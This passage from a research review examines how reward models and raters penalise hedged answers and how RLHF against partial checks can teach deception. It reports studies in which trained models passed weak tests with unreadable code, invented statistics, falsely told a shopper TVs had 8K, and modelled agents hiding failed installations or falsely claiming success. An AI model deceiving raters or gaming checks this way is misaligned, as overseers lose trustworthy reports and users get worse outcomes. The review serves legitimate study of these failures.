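Some of the improvement may come from responses that give the listener no answer to accept. In the automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from under 1%. The ordering encourages this because it ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a correct answer that the listener accepts. The standard that Fein and colleagues use would rank the correct answer higher. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27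 to 0.55 and its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The experiment doesn't show that people liked the hedged answers. A rater could use "I'm not too sure" to reject a wrong answer and still prefer a model that never hedged. The method keeps such a preference out of the labels, but this requires questions with known answers. Training also made the model blunter when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh", which the researchers admit some people might find rude.

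### Reactions to uncertain AI answers

According to a summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges in AI search answers made users' own answers more accurate, but lowered their confidence in the AI's answer and their willingness to act on it. If asked to rate the AI's answers, those users might well have rated the most helpful ones lower. The summary also describes a science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke (2023), in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect.

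The contrast between usefulness and satisfaction is greater when an AI admits it can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI responses. Some responses were correct and some were wrong. Most participants also saw either two or four responses that said only that the AI was unable to answer. The paper calls these admissions of inability "refusals". Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

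Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least with admissions. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points above wrong ones, and the two kinds together averaged 1.94 points above admissions, so wrong answers scored roughly 1.6 points above admissions. Failing to notice errors does not fully explain this, because participants rated wrong answers as clearly less accurate than correct ones and still found them more satisfying than no answer.

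Giving a reason for an admission increased satisfaction when admissions were rare. In some groups, the AI added that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When two of 18 responses were admissions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with those responses from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were admissions, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even the better-received admissions were rated well below wrong answers.

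Admissions didn't make the AI's other answers more credible either, as participants rated them no more accurate than the answers of an AI that always replied. Average satisfaction was 3.38 when the AI always replied and 3.21 when it gave two explained admissions. Combining 16 ratings that average 3.38 with two ratings of 1.91 gives an average of about 3.22, so the admissions don't seem to have changed people's view of the other 16 answers.

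Participants had some reason to be dissatisfied. The questions covered general subjects such as health and law and had known answers, so most people would expect a capable AI to answer them. Questions that nobody could answer might have produced a different result, as the sports forecasts did for human advisers.

Selective hedging may make people more likely to accept the errors it misses. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 69% of the moves that the AI worker hedged based on its own uncertainty were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong moves it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe. However, none of the differences between the self-hedged and unhedged conditions was statistically significant, so the increase may be due to chance.

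### How firmly each condition is established

The strongest evidence that people accept or reward uncertainty comes from cases where they get feedback on whether advice was correct. In several experiments with different tasks, researchers set the advisers' confidence and found that people judged a confident adviser more harshly than an unsure one after both proved wrong. The same could happen in AI training if developers showed raters a reference answer or a test result before they chose between responses. Ordinary comparisons seldom include either, and the low demand for paid feedback suggests that many raters wouldn't seek it out.

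Large studies of sports forecasts provide strong evidence that people prefer a specific probability to an unqualified prediction, and the effect on their choices is very large. The evidence is much weaker for AI answers about settled facts. Nobody appears to have asked raters to compare AI answers that differ only in whether they express doubt as "I'm not sure", "probably" or a percentage. That experiment would be cheap, and it would show whether the penalty in preference data applies to uncertainty in general or mainly to vague ways of expressing it.

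Evidence shows that well-placed hedges help readers make better decisions, but not that readers prefer the hedged answers. In a single experiment, explaining an admission of inability reduced dissatisfaction but did not remove it. The effect of telling raters to reward humility is still a guess.

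## How reward models score hedged and confident answers

Raters' preferences usually reach a language model through a reward model, which can weaken, copy or exaggerate the pattern in its labels. In three experiments, researchers gave reward models text that differed only in how sure it sounded. Expressing doubt generally lowered the score, often even when the answer was wrong. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test, and it isn't clear how much of it comes from human raters.

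### Scores for sentence openings

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched the OpenAssistant reward model's training labels for hedges, then tested the model itself. The questions were about national capitals, and each response was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city after it. Across 183 question-and-response pairs built from 30 common openings, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

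If these are Bradley-Terry scores, they can be converted into predicted win rates. The last column gives the actual win rates in the labels, assuming the paper's 8% and 9% differences are percentage points.

| Comparison | Score gap | Predicted win rate | Win rate in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain over hedged | 5.9 | 99.7% | 54.5% |
| Plain over strengthened | 3.2 | 96% | 54.5% |
| Strengthened over hedged | 2.7 | 94% | 54% |

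The reward model seems to have turned a near-even split into near-certainty. This could plausibly happen if a rare phrase such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" loses in every training pair where it appears. The training loss then keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no moderate gap minimizes it.

The win rates in the labels also understate how much a hedge matters when two texts are otherwise identical, because real pairs differ in other ways that often decide the choice. Suppose those other differences lead two people to agree on about 75% of pairs, close to the agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found. In a simple model, a hedge would then have to lower the score by about 0.36 to produce the 54.5% win rate, instead of 0.18 if nothing else differed. This adjustment is far too small to explain a gap of 5.9.

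The more serious problem is that the responses contained no answer. The reward model may have scored the hedged openings as failures to answer, because "I'm not sure" can stand alone as a complete reply, whereas the plain openings were unfinished sentences. Developers train reward models on whole responses, so scores for these fragments may not carry over to real answers.

Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on complete answers. If the gap of 5.9 held there, direct answers should nearly always outscore hedged ones, but direct wrong answers outscored hedged wrong ones only about 66% of the time. This evidence is also weak, because the reward model was roughly at chance in picking correct answers over wrong ones. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the penalty on fragments measures the penalty on real answers.

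To find when GPT-3 switched from hedges to strengtheners, Zhou and colleagues compared three successive versions: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and one trained with RLHF. Only the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. For LLaMA-2, they could compare only the base models with versions that had gone through both later training stages.

The reward model's scores suggest why strengtheners might become more common even though raters showed no preference for them. Most of the test prompts told the language model to express its certainty, so a plain statement was a less natural reply. Of the two remaining options, the reward model scored strengtheners 2.7 points higher than hedges. This explanation is tentative because OpenAI and Meta did not use the OpenAssistant reward model to train these language models.

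Without such prompts, explicit claims of certainty seem rare. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 2.1% of wrong answers sounded assertive. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so training has not eliminated hedging.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence as a number and kept the answers complete. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to each answer. They also added an instruction before the question to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They drew low confidence scores at random from 0 to 3 and high ones from 7 to 10.

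Two of the tests compared an answer with an identical copy that had a different confidence score. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version more reward, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. This is reasonable for a good answer, but a wrong answer should get more reward when its confidence score is low.

The reversed-confidence test paired the two answers again, with low confidence attached to the better one and high confidence to the worse one. The better answer should still score higher, but the worse one scored higher substantially more often than in the original pairs.

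The result has two limitations. The bias was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction about confidence, so the instruction probably drew attention to the number. Also, the worse answer in a RewardBench pair may be accurate but less helpful, in which case high confidence in its accuracy could be justified.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies, both for use with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair: the chosen answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. It minimizes the average of

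−log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when it expresses confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected answer higher when it expresses doubt. Where the datasets allowed it, the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality. In some math data, for example, the chosen and rejected answers reached the same solution, so penalizing confidence in the rejected one would have been a mistake.

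The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence rating from an answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The adjusted reward is

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set w to 2, which simplifies the formula to r = r̄ + 2s(r̂ − r̄). Confidence then works like a stake in a bet. For an answer one point above average, full confidence doubles the lead to two points and zero confidence cancels it. For an answer one point below average, full confidence doubles the loss.

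A weakness of this formula is that it favors extreme bets. A model does best by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average, even slightly, and no confidence otherwise. It never gains by reporting 70% confidence when it has a 70% chance of being right.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Separation measures how well stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

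| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 46.1 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 | 46.5% | 42.5 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 39.9 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 34.9 | 0.49 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons they report. This is probably because accuracy often rose by more than confidence did. When a model's stated confidence is always near 100%, higher accuracy alone improves its calibration.

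Both remedies reduced calibration error further, but they didn't reliably improve the separation between correct and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the PPO-C model's stated confidence was no better than guessing at identifying its errors. Much of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence in general, which helps on average but doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimization did better. On TruthfulQA, it cut the calibration error of a Mistral model from 29.1 to 10.4 and raised separation from 0.57 to 0.62. Training on the same answer pairs without the confidence terms cut the error to 21.2, so about two fifths of the reduction came from the additional training data.

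Strengthening the correction in PPO-C by raising w from 0.5 to 2 reduced the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 15.5 to 4.6, but slightly lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational quality, from 8.03 to 7.87.

### A spoken hedge on right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models rank direct correct answers first and direct wrong ones last, as the paper's standard requires. They scored answers phrased as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" for questions from four test sets covering math, general knowledge and reasoning. They used four reward models near the top of a public ranking and the older OpenAssistant model.

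The table shows their results averaged over the four test sets. The first column is calculated by adding the reported drop in accuracy to the second column.

| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, both direct | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Drop (points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 | 33.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 | 5.3% |
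| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 | 12.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 | 26.3% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 | 5.4% |

The first column is the control, where neither answer is hedged. The average drop is 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama, for instance, picked the correct answer nearly three quarters of the time when both answers were direct, but less than half the time when only the correct one was hedged.

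Direct wrong answers beat hedged wrong ones in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where the hedged version won 62.6% of the time.

The last column can't be compared directly with human win rates, because a reward model always gives the same score to the same text. If raters chose the direct version of every pair 52% of the time, an accurate reward model would score that version slightly higher in every pair, giving it a 100% win rate without exaggerating the raters' preference. The drop in accuracy is a better guide to the size of the penalty for hedging, because it shows that the penalty was often larger than the reward for being right.

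The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a set of academic questions, Skywork-Llama scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 98.6% when it couldn't. A reward model that treated hedges sensibly would penalize them less when it couldn't identify the correct answer.

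### Removing the direction for hedging

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, or a vector, h. The researchers averaged these vectors over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along it:

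h_new = h − (p · h)p.

This works if hedging mainly shifts the vector along a single direction. A reward model's last step is typically a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so a shift along p changes the score in proportion to its size. Removing the component along p removes that contribution. A separate test supported the single-direction assumption. In Skywork-Qwen 8B, a simple classifier separated hedged from direct answers with a score of 0.93 before one direction was removed and 0.56 afterwards, where 0.5 is guessing.

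The correction almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. Across the five reward models, the remaining effect of a hedge ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Hedged wrong answers now beat direct wrong ones between 46% and 70% of the time, on average over the test sets. The scores also better reflected the reward models' own ability. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama now scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 34% when it couldn't.

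The first of those figures should ideally be 100%, and the shortfall is a drawback of the correction. When the four newer reward models could identify the correct answer, the correction made them score a needlessly hedged version higher in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and test set. This was rare before the correction. Training on the corrected scores might therefore produce a model that hedges some answers it should state plainly.

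The correction changed the four newer models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, by at most 0.6 points. For 257 cases in which the correction changed the preferred answer, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate on a ten-point scale how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones, so the direction captured more than the one phrase used to find it.

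A similar method worked less consistently on explicit labels such as "confidence: high". It raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen 8B's preferred label and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama, removing the full component reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. Skywork-Llama already used the labels fairly well, and full removal took out useful information along with the bias.

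When questions have known answers, developers can avoid the problem by not using a reward model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero when p > λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 100, the paper's suggestion for medical diagnosis, the threshold is 99%. With λ = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing never scores worse on average than saying "I don't know". The rule covers only whether to answer, so it doesn't teach a model how to hedge the answers it gives.

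### AI judges that favor or penalize hedges

Many developers use a language model instead of people to label pairs, and these AI judges don't all treat hedges alike. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether expressions of certainty or doubt changed judges' verdicts when they didn't affect correctness. Most of the judges marked down both, and hedges more heavily. The OpenAssistant scores show a similar pattern, with plain statements ranked first and hedges last.

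In image description, the bias can favor hedging instead. Liang and colleagues found this in VLFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4V, where the preferred answers contained more hedging even among answers of similar length.

Liang and colleagues also used these labels to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with direct preference optimization. They counted hedges in its answers before and after training, which makes their study the most direct evidence here of how a preference about hedging carries over from labels to a model's behavior.

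| Test set | Answers with a hedge before | After | Total hedges before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% | 98% | 1,413 | 3,075 |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% | 441 | 1,046 |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% | 20 | 142 |

The preference for hedges in the labels was small by comparison. Hedges appeared in 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones, so an answer with a hedge was preferred about 52% of the time, a log-odds of 0.09. The preference against hedges in Zhou and colleagues' datasets was similar in size (−0.12). On AMBER, training multiplied the odds that an answer contained a hedge by about 13.

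Training on answers from 12 different models could have made LLaVA wordier or changed its style in other ways, which may explain some of this increase. Counting hedges after training on the same answers with neutral labels would show how much of the increase the judge's preference caused. Liang and colleagues constructed such labels by scoring how well the image supports each answer, and the preferred and rejected answers then contained almost equal numbers of hedges. However, their hedge counts from before and after training cover only the AI judge's labels.

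The increase in hedging did not come with more invented objects. After training on the AI judge's labels, the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 35.6% to 32.7%. With the image-based labels instead, it fell to 17.2%, but those descriptions also covered less of what was in the picture.

Some developers now guard against excessive hedging in this kind of training. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, reduces the reward when a caption's uncertain phrases exceed a limit that rises with its length. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to 61%. The penalty is meant to stop a model from gaming an AI judge by hedging everything. Training against a judge that rewards hedging can thus leave a model as badly calibrated as training against one that penalizes it.

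### Why a reward model's bias may not be a human one

A reward model's biases may not come from human raters, most obviously because the labels it was trained on may not come from people. This is the case for VLFeedback, most of the Tulu 3 data and possibly one of the OpenAssistant reward model's four datasets. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models and did not trace their biases to particular labels, so their results can't show whether human raters were responsible.

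A reward model can learn to penalize hedges even from raters who have no bias against them. Hedged answers are wrong more often, and a reward model that can't check the facts may use the hedge as a clue. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones were wrong. If a hedged and an unhedged answer are paired, and each is right or wrong independently at those rates, raters who choose the correct answer when there is only one, and otherwise choose at random, would pick the hedged answer 38% of the time. A reward model that relies only on wording would then learn to score hedged answers about 0.49 lower.

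When an experimenter adds a hedge to a correct answer, the learned association between hedges and bad answers becomes misleading, and the reward model appears biased. For training purposes it is biased, because it will penalize honest doubt. But if the raters were already fair to hedges, instructing them to be fairer wouldn't help. Developers would need training pairs in which hedges appear equally often on good and bad answers, or a correction to the reward model itself.

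A reward model's penalty for hedging depends on the language model it was built from as well as on the labels it was trained on. The three Skywork reward models went through the same training process but started from different language models, and their average penalties for a hedge ranged from 23.1 to 30.6 points.

A similar doubt applies to the confidence scores in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, who note that ordinary preference data seldom include numerical confidence ratings. Reward models therefore had little chance to learn from raters that "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2". They may have generalized from a dislike of verbal hedges. They may also have inherited an association between high ratings and good work from the text used to pretrain the underlying language model.

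To find out how much of the penalty for hedging comes from people, researchers could give raters the same pairs that Fein and colleagues gave the reward models, in which the answers differ only in the hedge. They could then train a reward model on those labels and compare its score gaps with the log-odds of the raters' choices. Larger gaps would mean that the model amplifies the raters' preference, and matching gaps would mean that the whole penalty comes from the raters.

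## Raters who cannot fully check the work

A rater with no bias against hedging may still reward a false claim of success, because they can't penalize a failure they don't see. This is likely on long tasks, where checking the work can take more time than the rater has. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to pass incomplete checks. People then approved more of the models' work, though barely more of it was correct. Part of this experiment has serious faults, but a formal model in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), shows how the same problem can arise even when raters judge sensibly.

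### Training against a partial check

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), picked one of two options and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test, each of which ran the program on one input and checked the output. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average.

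The researchers then trained the models with PPO, using two reward models for the questions. They trained one to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63). Full correctness correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

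For the final evaluation, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

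| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They were no less careful after the training, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

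Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the rater's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In one case, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the one written before passed 58.3%, but only the later program passed all the rater's tests.

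An assertive tone can't explain the programming result, because the raters were judging code, which contains no hedges or strengtheners. Even in the question task, persuasion did not always depend on sounding sure. In one example, both versions of the model wrote "I think Answer B is right", but the trained version convinced the rater with made-up statistics.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize actual correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks and, when wrong, misled raters far less often. This suggests that the incomplete reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

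### Faults in the experiment

Wen and colleagues describe their training setup as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. They also asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified more than 86% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer.

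In most cases, the model couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't detect whether it had, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model and gave both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

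The missing passages may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They took this to mean the model had stopped exploiting the reward. But Wen and colleagues' criterion only requires approval to rise more than correctness, which can happen when accuracy is flat. The rerun had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would still have approved more wrong answers.

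Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters also have limited information. That is true of many raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, and the original paper mentions neither restriction. The figures for the question task are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are still consistent with the narrower claim that training against a judge who can't see the evidence rewards persuasion.

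This criticism applies less to the programming result, because a program has to partly work to pass the two easiest tests. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training for this task. The increase in raters' errors on programs was also based on only ten people and was barely significant (p = 0.049).

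### Showing raters the outcome first

If missing information is the cause, giving raters that information should remove the effect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that had access to the features of three products. A larger language model played both the customer and the rater. A purchase was worth −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement and between 0 and 1, depending on price, if it did. Buying nothing was worth 0.

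When the simulated rater gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. The trained chatbot told one customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. When the rater learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K.

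The same model acted as rater in both conditions, so the difference came from the information it had, not from how it rated wording. Because the rater was a model, the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is with human raters. But in a separate test, people made better choices with the chatbot trained on outcomes and were more satisfied with it.

Training for approval doesn't necessarily make a model sound more certain. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and several kinds of misleading language became more common. On political questions, the largest increase (about 9.8%) was in weasel words, vague phrases that avoid a clear commitment. These phrases are similar to hedges, so a model trained only to drop expressions of doubt would probably use fewer of them.

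### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues study an agent that knows everything that happens during a task and a rater who sees only part of it, such as a log file. Let G be the true value of what happened. The rater considers the events that could have produced the log, decides how likely each one is, and gives the log the average of their values. Call this average G_obs. When the rater compares two logs,

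P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(G_obs(A) − G_obs(B))),

where β measures how consistently the rater picks the log that seems better. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the apparent value in place of the reward score. The rater in this model has no feelings about hedges and wants exactly what the user wants. Apart from random variation in the choices, the rater's only problem is missing information.

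Standard RLHF then favors whatever behavior has the highest average G_obs. The rater can misjudge a piece of work in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to the behavior that would truly be best for the user. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it increases the rater's average overestimation and looks better to the rater as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces the rater's average underestimation but delivers less true value.

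Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates both with childhood housework in an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the room look cleaner than it is. Carrying a broom through the living room so that parents watching television see the work is overjustification. It gives them a more accurate impression but slows the cleaning and blocks their view.

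The main theorem applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. If RLHF selects behavior that is not truly the best, and would not have selected the truly best behavior, then the selected behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always selects the wrong behavior, and "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here. Emmons explains that an agent can arrive at such behavior by trial and error, without understanding what the rater believes.

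### A failed installation, with numbers

One of Lang and colleagues' examples shows when an agent benefits from hiding a failure. The agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and now has to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can install CUDA normally, which leaves an error message in the log if it fails, or suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace. Suppose a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than a visible one.

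Successes always appear in the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater therefore knows that it isn't installed, but not whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. A silent log then scores

h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h.

| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Score if h = 0.5 | Score if h = 0.9 |
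|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | Error message | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Agent never tried | Nothing | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

Hiding a failure scores higher than disclosing it when 1 − 6h > −4, or when h is below 5/6 (about 83%). A rater with h = 0.5 scores the hidden failure 2 points above the disclosed one. With β = 1, this rater would choose the hidden failure 88% of the time, although it is worse for the user. A rater with h = 0.9 would choose it only 40% of the time.

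If a hidden failure does r points more harm than a visible one, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r). With r = 5, a rater who thinks concealment more likely than not is suspicious enough to deter it. With r = 0, only certainty would remove the advantage of concealment.

Suspicion can also lead a rater to reward the wrong behavior, because the rater can't distinguish a hidden failure from a sensible decision not to try. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. Not trying is then worth 1 point to the user, and trying openly is worth −2.5 on average. But the rater with h = 0.9 scores the silent log at −4.4, so the agent gets a better score through overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail and showing the error.

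In another of their examples, RLHF selects the wrong behavior no matter how much the rater trusts a silent log. The agent has to install NumPy, with a 50% chance of success, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but annoys the user. The quiet installation is best for the user. If the rater thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation and still gets credit for it. Below 30%, it selects the agent that produces the long log.

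A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four such cases. Standard RLHF chose the wrong behavior in all four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right behavior in three. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea with a robot hand that sometimes only appeared on video to be grasping a ball. If the developer knows that the rater thought the hand was grasping the ball, the developer can treat the rater's approval as favoring grasping rather than holding the hand in front of the ball. In practice, developers seldom know what a rater believed, and beliefs differ between raters.

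### When the agent reports its own result

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, so they leave out agents that tell the rater how a task went. Their theorem covers an agent that suppresses an error message but not one that falsely reports "installation complete". *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language-model agents that evaluators judge mainly by final outcomes.

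A small change to the numbers suggests that false reports are harder to deter than silence. Suppose the rater sees no log, only the agent's statement that the task succeeded or failed. A success is worth 10, an admitted failure −5 and a failure reported as a success −6. If the rater thinks that a claim of success has probability q of being true, the claim scores

10q − 6(1 − q) = 16q − 6.

This beats an admission of failure whenever q is above 1/16, or about 6%. When a response claims success, unlike with a silent log in the CUDA example, the task may have succeeded, so the rater would have to disbelieve almost every such claim to remove the advantage.

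Even a rater who knows exactly how often the claims are true may not be suspicious enough. Suppose an agent always claims success and succeeds half the time. An accurate rater would set q at 0.5, score each claim at 2, and nearly always prefer it to an admission scored at −5. Yet the user would be better off with an agent that succeeded equally often and admitted its failures, which would average 2.5 instead of 2. A rater who compares single reports cannot reward that difference. The rater would have to check some of the claims or judge an agent on its whole record.

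### Distaste for doubt and inability to check

Suppose a rater prefers a false "All nine tests pass" to an honest "I'm not sure that all the tests pass". The rater may dislike expressions of doubt, or may have believed the false report. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs to vary the wording and the rater's access to the test results independently.

| Comparison | Rater who dislikes doubt but can check | Rater who can't check but doesn't mind doubt |
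|---|---|---|
| Two reports of the same known result, one of them hedged | Prefers the unhedged report | Has no preference |
| False "All nine tests pass" against true "Two of the nine tests fail", with no test results shown to the second rater | Prefers the true report | Prefers the false report |
| The same two reports, with test results shown to both | Prefers the true report | Prefers the true report |

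The first comparison resembles the tests in which Fein and colleagues added a hedge to an otherwise identical answer. The second resembles the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which raters approved code that failed tests they hadn't thought to write. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a rater fooled by a false report may not object to hedges.

The two causes can also work together. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can make factual errors harder to notice, so tone may affect how well raters check. An inability to check can also look like a dislike of doubt. Participants in the experiments by Sah and colleagues probably preferred confident advisers largely because they guessed those advisers were more accurate, since the preference reversed once both confident and less confident advisers had proved wrong. But better information won't remove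 every preference. Nahar and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with admissions of inability than with answers they rated as less accurate.

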